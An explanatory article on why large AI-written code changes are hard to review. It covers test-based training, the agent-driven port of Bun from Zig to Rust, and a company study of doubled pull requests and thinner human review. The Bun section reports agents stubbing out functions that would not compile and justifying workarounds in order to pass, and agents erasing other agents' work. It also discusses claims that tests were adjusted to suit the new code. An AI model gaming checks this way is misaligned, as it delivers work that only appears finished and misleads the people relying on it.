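# Large AI-written code changes: why they are hard to review, and how unclear instructions and training data affect their quality

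## What has to happen between a request and merged code

A coding agent is a language model that reads a code repository (where a software project keeps its files and their history), edits files and runs commands to complete a task. Older programming assistants suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, while an agent takes an instruction and returns a finished set of changes, sometimes a very large one. This has moved much of the work from writing code to checking it, which is slow. Code can pass every automatic test and still do something nobody wanted, introduce a security hole, or make the next change to the program harder than necessary.

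Some large developers report that models now write most of their new code. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, put Claude's share of contributions to its codebase at more than 90% in September 2026 in the filing for its stock-market listing. That figure is self-reported, and Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or state how much of the generated code is used without human edits. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). By October he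 was calling that number "meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google touches, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that the share across the industry remains unmeasured.

### From the request to the merge

Suppose a small web service has no user accounts yet, and a member of the team tells the agent to add a page where new users can register with a username, an email address and a password. This instruction is the specification, meaning whatever defines what the code should do. A specification can also be a set of tests, an existing program that the new code has to imitate, or a formal statement. The instruction here omits what should happen when two people choose the same username, and whether the service needs to confirm the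 email address. Programmers call a task underspecified when its description leaves out information that the right solution depends on. The agent then has to guess or ask.

The agent searches the repository for the service's existing pages, the database it uses and the libraries it loads, then writes the new function. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a function in about twenty lines of Python. It takes the three fields from the web form, pastes them into a database command, adds the username to a separate spreadsheet file, runs the command and returns "Success". The paper marks three defects in the function, although it looks finished.

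The agent then runs tests. A test is a short program that calls the code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test might register a user called ada, then check that the database has a row for ada. When a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and runs the test again, often many times. Some tests already belong to the project. The agent writes others along with the feature, and if it has misread the request, it is likely to write the same misreading into those tests. Benchmarks and training exercises for agents often grade the solution with hidden tests, which the agent does not see while working.

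Once the tests pass, the agent (or the person directing it) opens a pull request, a set of code changes proposed for review before they join the main code. It consists mainly of the diff, a line-by-line record of added and removed code, usually with a short description above it. In many projects, a server then runs the tests again on a clean machine. It may also run static analysis, which automatically checks the code for defects without running it.

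Then, in most projects, a person reviews the change. According to *Code Review in the Classroom* (2020), reviewers using the usual tools see the code, discuss particular lines with its owner and propose alterations, and the process ends with a patch or with the change being discarded. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company where pull requests outgrew the capacity to review them, calls a review substantive when it includes a human-written comment and calls it a silent approval when a human approves without one. The record of a silent approval doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully for an hour or only glanced at it.

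Finally, a maintainer decides whether to merge the change, which means accepting it into the main code. A maintainer is a person responsible for a code project. Once the registration page is merged, other features build on it, and the next agent that searches the repository will find it as an example of how this service does things.

### Four things that people call quality

He and colleagues sort the faults of generated code into eight dimensions, based partly on ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality. Four aspects of quality matter most when following a change from request to merge: correct behaviour, match with what the requester wanted, security, and ease of later change. Tests are good evidence of correct behaviour and progressively worse evidence of the other three, in that order.

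Code behaves correctly when it does what its specification states. The registration function fails to do so on some machines because it adds the username to the spreadsheet file with a call that newer versions of pandas, a data-handling library, no longer support. A test that registers a user crashes under a newer version but passes under an older one. A test result therefore holds only for the inputs chosen and the library versions on the machine that ran it. The function also doesn't handle database errors. If the database is unavailable, the user gets an error page, but the username has already gone into the spreadsheet file, so the file and the database disagree. A test could reveal this only if its author thought to make the database fail.

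A program can meet its specification and still not do what the requester wanted. Suppose the team wanted one account per email address, but nobody wrote that down. Unless the database forbids duplicates, the function that creates accounts will accept the same address twice, and every test will pass. Tests can show that a program does what the requester wanted only where their author knew what that was and checked for it.

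Security is harder again. The function pastes whatever the user types straight into the database command, so a visitor who types fragments of the command language into the username field can alter what the database does. This is the classic attack known as SQL injection. A test can show that one known attack fails, which falls well short of showing that none will succeed. Static analysis does better on this particular fault, since the dangerous pattern is visible in the text of the code. (The categories overlap in practice. An honest customer called O'Brien can break the same command with the apostrophe in his name, which makes the security hole an ordinary malfunction as well.)

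Maintainability, or how easily code can be changed later, hardly shows in test results. Tests run the code and compare outcomes, so a tidy program and a tangled one with the same outcomes get the same results. The function keeps each username in both the database and the spreadsheet file, so whoever later builds a page for deleting accounts has to know about both. Good tests do help with later changes, because they warn programmers who have broken something, but a pass today does not show how long the next change will take.

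### What reviewers are there to do

Code review lets a project look for what its tests miss. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces the practice to Fagan's 1976 paper on formal code inspections at IBM, which had six stages, from planning to follow-up, and took up to 3% of a project's total effort. Review today is lighter. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) cites Bacchelli and Bird's definition of it as informal, tool-based and regular.

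*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) cites a survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft, which found that the main reason for code review was to find defects. According to *The End of Code Review*, however, reviewers' comments are mostly style corrections, minor improvements and questions about intent, and another study at Microsoft concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind.

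Reviewers also judge the design. A reviewer of the registration page might notice that the service already has a shared function for safe database access, or ask whether the spreadsheet file should exist. Tests are poorly suited to these questions because the answers depend on how the code fits the rest of the program and what the team plans to do with it.

The remaining purpose of review is to spread knowledge of the code. Someone who has read the registration function carefully can repair it when its author is on holiday. *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023) discusses evidence that this knowledge passes in both directions between author and reviewer. When an agent writes the code, the reviewer may still learn it, but the agent does not reliably retain corrections for its next task unless someone records them in the project's instructions or the tool stores them.

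*The End of Code Review* argues that coding agents supersede human inspection, and reviewers' poor record on deep bugs gives the argument some support. The argument is weaker for the other purposes of review. An automatic reviewer may well find an SQL injection, but if nobody on the team reads the function, nobody on the team will understand it. The Microsoft study that found review caught so few bugs also concluded that review is mainly valuable for knowledge transfer and maintainability, so it supports keeping human reviewers as much as replacing them. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, treat review as the control point that determines whether an agent improves or damages software, depending on people's expertise and how the team organises the work. They based this account on blog posts and forum threads, which record what practitioners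 argue rather than what they do, and they offer it as a theory for others to test.

The diff alone is a poor guide for any of these purposes, because it shows the outcome of a series of decisions but not the decisions themselves. The spreadsheet file, for example, may be there because the requester told the agent that the marketing team opens it every Monday, or because the agent copied the practice from an old script in the repository. A reviewer should keep the line if marketing needs it and delete it if nobody does, but the diff is the same in both cases.

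When a colleague wrote the change, the reviewer can ask them to explain it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, says modern review assumes that each change has an identifiable human behind it who can understand, explain and maintain it. When an agent wrote the change, the person who gave the instruction may never have read the code. The agent can produce a fluent explanation on demand, but it may not give the actual reason a line is there. Reviewers can therefore do their job much better if they also have the original request, the assumptions the agent made about anything the request left out, and the alternatives it dropped. This matters more as changes grow, because attention is limited, and Agarwal and colleagues note that a change's size, spread across files and presentation all affect the load on the reviewer and the chance of finding a defect.

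### How a code model learns, and where faults get in

Much of what ends up in a diff comes from how the model learned to program. Developers first pretrain the model on a training corpus, a large collection of code and text. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a file, and the developers' software adjusts it slightly after each error. This teaches it syntax, naming habits and the usual way to open a database. The corpora also contain noise, obsolete calls and insecure practices, as He and colleagues note, and the model picks these up too. The prediction task by itself makes the model more likely to write lines that programmers have written often, whether they are good or bad.

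The next step is fine-tuning, which trains the existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as instructions paired with good answers. Developers may also have people compare the model's answers, then train it towards the preferred ones. Another important method for coding agents is reinforcement learning on tests, in which a model attempts coding tasks and earns a reward when its code passes the tests. The reward makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in a successful attempt. Nobody has to write an example solution, so the method is attractive where tests already exist. However, the reward doesn't account for flaws that the tests miss. If the tests for a registration task never try a malicious username, the function that pastes user input into the database command earns the same reward as a safe one.

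A fault in merged code can therefore have entered at several points, and it is often difficult to tell which. The illustrative function, for example, has another weakness. It stores the password exactly as the user typed it, whereas good practice is to store only a scrambled form that is impractical to reverse. The fault may come from the request, which included a password but did not specify how to store it. It may equally come from the model's reading of the request, since a competent programmer would have assumed that safe storage was required. The model may also have learned the pattern from its training data, which may well include simplified teaching examples that store passwords unscrambled. The fault would then have passed the checks if the tests looked only for a new row in the database and the reviewer approved the change without comment. A clearer request, a question from the agent,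 cleaner training data or a stricter test might each have prevented it.

Outsiders can seldom tell from the finished code whether training data caused a fault in it. An example from He and colleagues compares a snippet of training code with a snippet of generated code. One fetches the weather and the other a share price, but both use urllib2, a module that Python 3 no longer has. The resemblance suggests that the model repeated what it had seen. But the pair is only an illustration, and the paper cautions that the model's architecture, the prompt and other text in its context also shape its output. Where developers keep their training data private, outsiders can't confidently trace a faulty line to its source. Experiments that change one property of the data, while keeping the model and how it is used constant, provide better evidence, but He and colleagues found few of them.

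## A million lines in one change: Bun's port from Zig to Rust

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner merged a pull request that translated all of Bun, a program he created, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser, installs packages, runs tests and bundles files for websites. The pull request added 1,009,257 lines in 2,188 files, according to GitHub figures collected for an outside audit two days after the merge (michaellady, 2026, *Lessons learned*). Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, puts the total 15 lines higher. Coding agents did the translation, and the whole job took eleven days.

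Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on Bun, and the company bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. The main account of the port therefore comes from the company that sells the model. Bun's code is public, though, so outsiders can check some of the claims.

### Why Sumner wanted to leave Zig

In Zig, the programmer must release each piece of memory once the program has finished with it. JavaScript has a garbage collector, which finds unused memory and releases it. Bun has to handle both kinds of memory, which makes mistakes easy. If one part of the program releases a block of memory that another part still uses (a use-after-free), the program may crash or read whatever now occupies the space. Releasing the same block twice (a double-free) can corrupt memory, and forgetting to release it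 (a leak) makes memory use grow. Sumner lists thirteen bugs that the team fixed in version 1.3.14, and most are of these kinds.

Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. It tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and adds code to free that memory when the owner goes out of scope. Programmers can bypass some of the compiler's checks in blocks marked "unsafe". Bun needs such blocks because it calls large C and C++ libraries.

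Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments. Sumner estimates that porting it by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no other improvements to Bun in the meantime, and he says the team would never have done it. Even with agents, he was doubtful at first. According to heise's *AI Porting*, he told critics on 5 May that there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out completely". He merged the port nine days later. By his account, he changed his mind when a high share of the tests began to pass and he saw how closely the Rust matched the Zig.

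### From the porting rules to the merge

Sumner chose a mechanical translation. Each Zig file would become a Rust file with the same structure and behaviour, and the team would make the result look more like ordinary Rust after the release. He also chose to translate everything at once, because a gradual port needs temporary code to join the two languages.

He began by discussing with Claude, for about three hours, how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude then wrote up the discussion as a porting guide, which *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes as a 600-line file of instructions. One rule bans Rust's asynchronous functions, since Bun has its own way of scheduling work. Another tells agents not to use raw pointers (memory addresses that the compiler does not check) just to avoid compiler errors.

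The next problem was lifetimes. A Rust programmer often has to declare how long a reference to a piece of memory stays valid, but Zig code contains no such declarations. Agents traced how the program used the fields of Bun's data structures and, wherever a field was hard to express in Rust, proposed a lifetime for it. Two other agents reviewed each proposal. The resulting table had 2,253 rows, according to michaellady, and the scripts had each translating agent look up the rows for its file. This kept the agents from settling the same question separately, and perhaps differently, in hundreds of places. Sumner read the guide and the table himself.

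He then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 Zig files. One agent translated each file, two compared the result with the original and the guides, and a fourth applied their corrections.

The full run went wrong within about two minutes because the agents shared one copy of the repository, and some ran commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the job across four copies with sixteen agents each. Two reviewing agents checked every line before it went into a commit, which is a saved batch of changes. At their peak the agents produced about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

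Sumner calls the checking adversarial review. Another instance of Claude reviews the change without seeing the author's reasoning, and is told to assume that the code is wrong. He argues that authors, human or model, are biased towards getting their own code accepted. Human reviewers work better with the author's reasons, but withholding them from the reviewing model prevents it from simply adopting the author's justification.

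In one of Sumner's examples, a reviewing agent found a memory fault in code that had compiled successfully. On Windows, Bun calls a C library to close a connection to another process, and the library finishes slightly later. The translated code passed the connection's memory to the library, but Rust automatically released that memory at the end of the block. The library would then have used the released memory and released it again. Sumner does not say how many faults such reviewers missed. Since the author and the reviewers were all Claude, they may also have shared blind spots.

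The next step was to fix about 16,000 compiler errors. Sumner's scripts saved the errors to files, grouped them by the part of the program they came from and gave them to the agents as a list of work. Each batch of fixes went through two adversarial reviews. Some agents replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner added a rule that reviewers should reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. He generally corrected the instructions that had led to bad code and let the agents repair the code itself.

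Once the program could start, the failing tests became the next list of work. On one version of Linux, Bun's test suite has 60,624 tests in 4,174 files and makes about 1.39 million individual checks. In the first two days on the project's test servers, the number of failing files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner required the whole suite to pass on all six combinations of operating system and processor before merging. He also checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the change on 14 May. The model usage up to then would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

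### What size does to a reviewer

At an assumed speed of 400 lines an hour, reading all the added lines would take about 2,500 hours, or 63 forty-hour weeks. Reading what the agents wrote in one minute at peak speed would take more than three hours. A reviewer checking the translation would also have to read the original half a million lines of Zig, which would take another 33 weeks. Even someone reading twice as fast would need most of a year for both.

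A team could divide the reading, but then nobody would have read the whole change, and some faults appear only when a reader connects several parts of it. For example, Bun keeps long file names in a shared list that grows in blocks. The Zig code calculated the size of each block, but the translation used a placeholder of 64, with a comment saying that a later phase would supply the proper value. The list could then hold only 270,272 names instead of 8.4 million, and real projects reached the new limit. That exposed an old counting error, which the agents had copied from the Zig. On macOS and Linux, the team had compiled the Zig version without checks for writing past the end of a block, but Rust keeps those checks, so the program stopped. A reviewer who read only the line with the placeholder would have seen a reasonable note about unfinished work. To predict the crash, they would have had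 to connect that line with the original calculation, the old error and the compiler settings.

The number of possible connections between files also grows faster than the number of files. Ten files form 45 pairs, while 2,188 files form about 2.4 million. The files in most pairs are unrelated, but a reviewer has no list of the pairs that are related.

Other faults come from assumptions that appear in neither version of the code. In one place, the Zig program used an assertion (a statement that something must be true) to check the result of adding a file to a list. The Rust line looked almost identical. In Zig, the assertion is an ordinary function, so the program always adds the file. In Rust, the release version of the program leaves out the assertion and everything inside its brackets, so the file is not added. This broke live reloading of web pages in some projects that used the release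 version, while the debugging version worked. A careful reviewer comparing the two lines could easily have approved the translation. Sumner says that most of the port's known regressions (things that worked before the port and broke because of it) came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

### The old program as a specification

The task suited agents because the existing Zig code served as an unusually complete specification. An agent could read it to answer almost any question about how the program should behave. In the registration page example from the previous section, nobody had said what should happen when two people choose the same username. The Zig code also gave agents a way to settle disagreements. According to michaellady, the scripts included an instruction for the deciding agent to treat any claim it couldn't verify against the Zig source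 as unconfirmed.

The tests also helped. The team had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and they call Bun from outside, so the same tests run on the Zig and Rust versions. Gergely quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". Gergely's conditions for repeating the port are an extremely robust test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on the model without knowing how well it will work. Few projects meet all of them. Paul Dix, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thinks that saying the agents merely had an old program to compare against understates the achievement, since someone still had to build the system of checks and direct the work.

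However, an existing program has drawbacks as a specification. A faithful translation copies its bugs, as happened with the counting error. The program also lacks information that the new language requires but the old one did not, which is why the agents had to reconstruct the lifetimes.

According to michaellady, the agents read the Zig source and ran the existing tests, but the port's scripts also didn't compare the Zig and Rust versions' results on a wide range of inputs. Differences that the tests didn't cover could go unnoticed. For example, when Bun read a file in a text format that uses two bytes per unit, and the file had an odd number of bytes, the Zig version ignored the leftover byte but the Rust version crashed. Running both versions on the same damaged files would probably have revealed the difference. The audit recommends this kind of comparison for any future port. It has to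 be done while the old version still runs.

### Unsafe code behind a safe interface

The most awkward finding for a port meant to improve memory safety appeared one day after the merge. Rust divides functions into safe and unsafe. A safe function may contain an unsafe block, but its author must then ensure that no caller can use the function to cause a memory error, because the compiler cannot verify what happens inside the block. Rust programmers call code that meets this standard "sound".

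One Bun function did not meet the standard. According to RC Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks*, the example in the bug report creates a path from a piece of text, releases the memory that holds the text, and then gets the path again, which returns a reference to the released memory. All three steps use only functions labelled safe, so the compiler reports no error. According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed fix marks the function as unsafe. This warns callers to take care but does not make the operation itself any safer. wesl.pages.dev's *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026) reports that the project's bot wrote the fix and Claude reviewed it.

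Bun's tests could all pass with this function in place, as long as Bun's own code never called it in the dangerous order. The fault matters for the next programmer or agent who relies on the label. Miri, the tool that demonstrated the problem, runs Rust code and checks for invalid use of memory. It can check only the code paths that are actually run, and Rust's documentation for the tool warns that it cannot ensure that code is sound.

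Sumner wrote in July that about 27,000 of Bun's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks, 78% of which were a single line. He expected the share of code in unsafe blocks to fall as the team reworked it. These figures help in planning an audit because they show where the unchecked operations are, but they are a poor measure of safety, since one function wrongly marked safe can cause memory errors in any code that calls it.

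The port's internal notes record another kind of memory fault, caused by a difference between the languages. The Rust compiler assumes that nothing else will change the memory behind certain references while they are in use, so it may reuse a value it has already read. In Bun, however, a function may call JavaScript partway through, and if the JavaScript changes that memory, the function may continue with an outdated value. The notes list 277 suspicious places, of which 73 survived adversarial review. An inspection of the compiled machine code confirmed errors in 23.

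By michaellady's count, the team fixed 22 of these before the merge. It also changed the script that generates much of Bun's code, so many functions no longer make the false promise. The remaining error was in one of four closely related functions. The notes had listed all four together with the same fix, but only the other three had received it. In a change this large, an agent can find a fault, describe it correctly and specify the right fix, and one of the places that need the fix can still be missed.

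### The dispute over the evidence

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, made the best-known objection in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asks how a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig version can justify merging a million unreviewed lines of Rust. He thinks the main way to remove bugs is to spend engineering time finding them, and that Bun had not done so.

His argument is strong on memory faults. The tests had missed a long series of them in Zig, so there was little reason to expect the same tests to find new ones in Rust. His argument is weaker on whether the new program behaves like the old one. Tens of thousands of tests pass on both versions, which is good evidence that the port preserved the behaviour they cover. Sumner also relied on the Rust compiler, which rules out many of the faults that the tests had missed. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew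 Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), which draws on two AI models as technical judges, points out that this protection stops where Bun meets the C libraries and the JavaScript engine's garbage collector. It also argues that tightening the Zig code enough to prevent these bugs would have amounted to a rewrite too, and that nobody knows which rewrite would have been cheaper.

Sumner and Kelley also differ on whether the Bun team was fuzzing Bun, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to provoke crashes. Sumner says the team was already doing this around the clock before the port. Kelley says the team told him on calls that they were not fuzzing anything. Neither gives dates, so both statements could be true of different periods.

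Kelley's word "unreviewed" is right only if AI review doesn't count. According to michaellady, no human reviewer approved the pull request, so it lacked even the silent approval described in the previous section. Sumner writes that he checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences between the Zig and the Rust and enforcing the two guides, and that he read "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. He doesn't say how much. At 400 lines an hour, a person reading day and night for all eleven days would have covered about a tenth of the added lines. He therefore read only a sample, and his main contribution as a reviewer was to supervise the process. That is a reasonable use of one expert's time, but he had also designed the process and had the final say on the merge. An approving review from a second engineer, even of only the riskiest code, would have added an independent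 judgement. The audit reaches a similar conclusion, although michaellady compiled it with the help of AI agents too.

Critics also complained that tests were changed to make the Rust version pass, Techzine reported. Sumner says no tests were skipped or deleted. The audit cites three commits from the 48 hours before the merge as a sign that the tests were shifting to suit the new program. Going by their titles, the evidence is mixed. Two make the suite stricter, one by undoing earlier changes to existing tests and the other by switching tests back on. The third does adjust tests to the Rust version, specifically tests that check that Bun reports an error when it reads extremely deeply nested files. Sumner explains that the Rust version needs less memory for each level, so it could read a file that was supposed to be too deep. In that case the old test reflected an incidental limit of the Zig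 version, and changing it was sensible. But someone still had to make that judgement, and an agent told to make every test pass is badly placed to do it.

The audit's complaint about records is harder to answer. Just before the merge, a commit removed the porting guide, the table of lifetimes and the lists of known differences and memory faults from the codebase. The merge then combined thousands of commits, including 49 that had undone earlier work, into one. Outsiders recovered the documents from the older history, but anyone who now looks up why a line exists will find only the entry "Rewrite Bun in Rust", which covers a million lines.

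### Regressions and releases since May

For three months after the merge, the Rust version was available only as a canary, an early build for people willing to test it, and in products whose makers chose to include it. michaellady counted 22 commits in the first two days after the merge. Fifteen were routine upkeep, and five fixed defects, including a crash when a background task shut down. Another dealt with 36 security findings. That commit's author had discarded three automatic fixes because two introduced new bugs and the third did not fix the vulnerability.

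Claude Code moved to the Rust version on 17 June. Sumner reports that it started 10% faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Outside Anthropic, the hosting company Prisma ran a script that had exposed a memory leak in Bun 1.3.14. Memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds on the old version, but stayed below about 120 MiB for all 4,096 rounds on the Rust version. Prisma also found that database connections now recovered after a paused server resumed, instead of freezing as they used to. The new version was better on the faults Prisma cared about, but these results can't show how much of the improvement came from Rust and how much from other repairs the team made at the same time.

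By 8 July Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port and said the team had fixed them all. He also counted 128 reproducible bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version had fixed. The two totals are not directly comparable, because the team had years of bug reports about the Zig version and only weeks of reports from early users of the Rust one. The team had also added more checks, including eleven rounds of AI security review and continuous fuzzing of the parts of Bun that read code and data files. The fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

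The stable release took longer than the port. In June Sumner announced Bun 1.4 for 7 July, but it appeared on 20 August, after also missing the later dates listed in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen). The release notes, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), report that this version passes 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the older JavaScript runtime that Bun aims to replace. This is useful evidence because the tests come from outside the Bun project. Version 1.4.3, announced on 10 October in *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), fixes another 166 issues, though that total alone doesn't show how many of them the port caused.

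Agents now write most of Bun's new changes as well. Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying in August that most of the project's pull requests come from "Claude prompting Claude". More than 5,000 pull requests were open at the time.

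## A company that doubled its pull requests

Bun's port gave reviewers a million lines at once. Reviewers can also fall behind on a steady stream of ordinary pull requests, and the most detailed measurements of this come from a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer emailed the company's several hundred engineers and asked them to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

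The company later gave its internal records to a group of researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, on condition that they not name it. Their study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. No company employee took part in the analysis. Outsiders can read the statistical code but not the data, so they cannot recheck the numbers.

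Conditions at the company were unusually good for coding agents. It paid for the tools without limits on users or usage, and about half of its roughly 1,000 repositories were created since 2024. The researchers therefore treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry. Developers first used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and then mostly Claude Code. The company labels pull requests it attributes to AI. By the spring of 2026, about 90% of all pull requests had the label, up from almost none before the mandate.

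The company met its target in the tenth month. An average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Merged pull requests per engineer, the measure in the email, rose more, to 2.31 times the earlier level. The 246 developers who were active throughout increased their output 2.3-fold, so changes in staff don't explain the rise.

### Estimating how much of the rise came from AI

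Output can double for reasons other than AI, for example because managers push everyone harder or the company starts new projects that are easier to work on. Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would not show whether AI caused the increase, because the early users opened far more pull requests than their colleagues even before they had the tools.

The researchers instead compared each developer with their own earlier record, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose Ana opens 20 pull requests a month, starts using an agent in September, and then opens 30, or 1.5 times as many. Meanwhile, colleagues who haven't changed their use of AI go from 20 to 24, or 1.2 times as many. Whatever helped the colleagues probably helped Ana too, so the researchers would attribute only the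 remaining increase to AI, which is 1.5 divided by 1.2, or a 25% rise.

The design is "staggered" because developers started using the tools at different times. If Ben starts in January, the researchers compare him with colleagues in the months around January, then combine many such comparisons into one estimate. They could not study the mandate this way because it took effect for everyone on the same day, so there was no one to compare with. Their sample had 564 developers with at least three active months, of whom 451 used the tools at some point and 113 had no recorded use.

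The method assumes that without AI, Ana's output would have followed the same path as her colleagues'. The records give this some support, because developers' output was flat in the months before they started using AI and rose only afterwards. The records can't rule out that Ana decided to work harder in the same month she tried the agent. But that would probably produce a single jump, and the gains in the data kept growing for at least nine months.

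The researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using the tools, and the rest came as they used them more. The estimate is lower than 2.09 because 2.09 is a plain before-and-after ratio, which includes the effect of everything that changed at the company. For the 1.46, the researchers gave each calendar month its own baseline, which removes anything that raised everyone's output that month, such as pressure from the mandate. A less strict version, with one baseline before the mandate and one after, gives 1.72.

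Using monthly baselines probably removes some of AI's own effect as well. Everyone got better models at the same time, and most developers were increasing their use during the same months, so part of the benefit looks like a company-wide trend. The comparison group also included some AI use, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use had opened at least one pull request with the AI label.

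Other problems could make 1.46 too high. The researchers measure accumulated use by the number of AI-written lines a developer has produced, and developers who are productive for other reasons will also produce more of those lines. Two stricter methods, which never use developers who have already adopted AI as the comparison group, estimate average gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. These estimates average over all the months after adoption, when the gain was still growing, so they should be compared with the ordinary method's 22% average with monthly baselines rather than with 1.46. The evidence that AI raised output is good, but the evidence for the size of the increase is considerably weaker.

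A public target also gives developers a reason to inflate the count, most simply by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The researchers found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active for only about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These results make it unlikely that developers inflated the count, but they don't measure how useful the extra code was. The code was also expensive to produce. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

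### Twice the load for each reviewer

Reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whether or not AI caused them. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of developers who acted as reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

The number of developers opening pull requests must have grown by about half, since 3.1 divided by 2.09 is roughly 1.5. So the number of reviewers kept up with the number of authors but not with each author's output. The pull request count also understates the added reading. Going by the study's monthly totals, the mean size of a pull request, as opposed to the median, grew by about 16%, so each reviewer faced roughly 2.4 times as many changed lines.

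The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive reviews fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests, and silent approvals stayed near 50%.

Percentages of a growing total can mislead, so the table below converts them into counts. It starts from 100 pull requests before the mandate and applies the study's approximate shares to the 310 after it.

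| Human review received | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People at the company did more reviewing than before, and the number of substantive reviews rose by two thirds. But there were also one and a half times as many reviewers, so each person commented on about as many pull requests as before. The researchers likewise found that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and most of the added work went into approvals without comment. To keep the old 39% coverage, the company would have needed almost twice as many substantive reviews as it got.

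Pull requests that no person reviewed grew fastest, rising about ninefold. Most of these probably had an automated review, because an AI tool posted a review on 84% of all pull requests in April 2026. But the study did not test how many defects those reviews caught.

Some of the added silent approvals may have done little harm, because the reviewer read the code and the automated review had already raised everything they would have mentioned. The records can't show how often that happened, but reviewers with twice as many pull requests, each somewhat longer than before, probably have less time for each one.

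### Why AI-authored changes wait longer

Automation did not make the human part of review faster. The researchers compared AI-labeled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for the number of lines and files. After the mandate, AI-labeled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge or rejection, and about 22% longer from the first saved change to that decision.

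Most of the extra time came after a reviewer had started. AI-authored pull requests waited about 15% longer for a reviewer, and their authors finished them slightly sooner. These pull requests received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of review, and people were just as likely to review them. The researchers infer that reviewers engaged more with these changes and that authors did not have to redo more of the work.

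That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. Developers may give agents more complicated jobs, and counting lines and files only partly measures complexity. The 20% is also the delay left after adjusting for size, so it leaves out part of the delay reviewers experienced. AI-authored pull requests had a median of 66 lines after the mandate, against 41 for the others, and larger changes usually take longer to review.

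The company's overall speed recovered because fewer pull requests went through substantive review, which stayed slow. At the worst point in 2025, one in ten merged pull requests took more than about 66 hours from start to finish, and that figure fell in early 2026. Among those with a substantive review, the figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, above its earlier level of about 63. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

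### Did quality hold?

The study's most reassuring finding is that developers did not have to undo or repair more of their recent work, relative to the amount of code. If thinner review had let many more defects through, they should have had to do more of both. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total.

The study estimates that, at the usage level of April 2026, reverts per developer increased 1.4-fold while total pull requests per developer increased 1.8-fold. A developer who used to open 100 pull requests, two of them reverts, would now open 180, nearly three of them reverts. The share of reverts would drop from 2% to about 1.6%, which is good news about the average change, but the team would have more failures to deal with.

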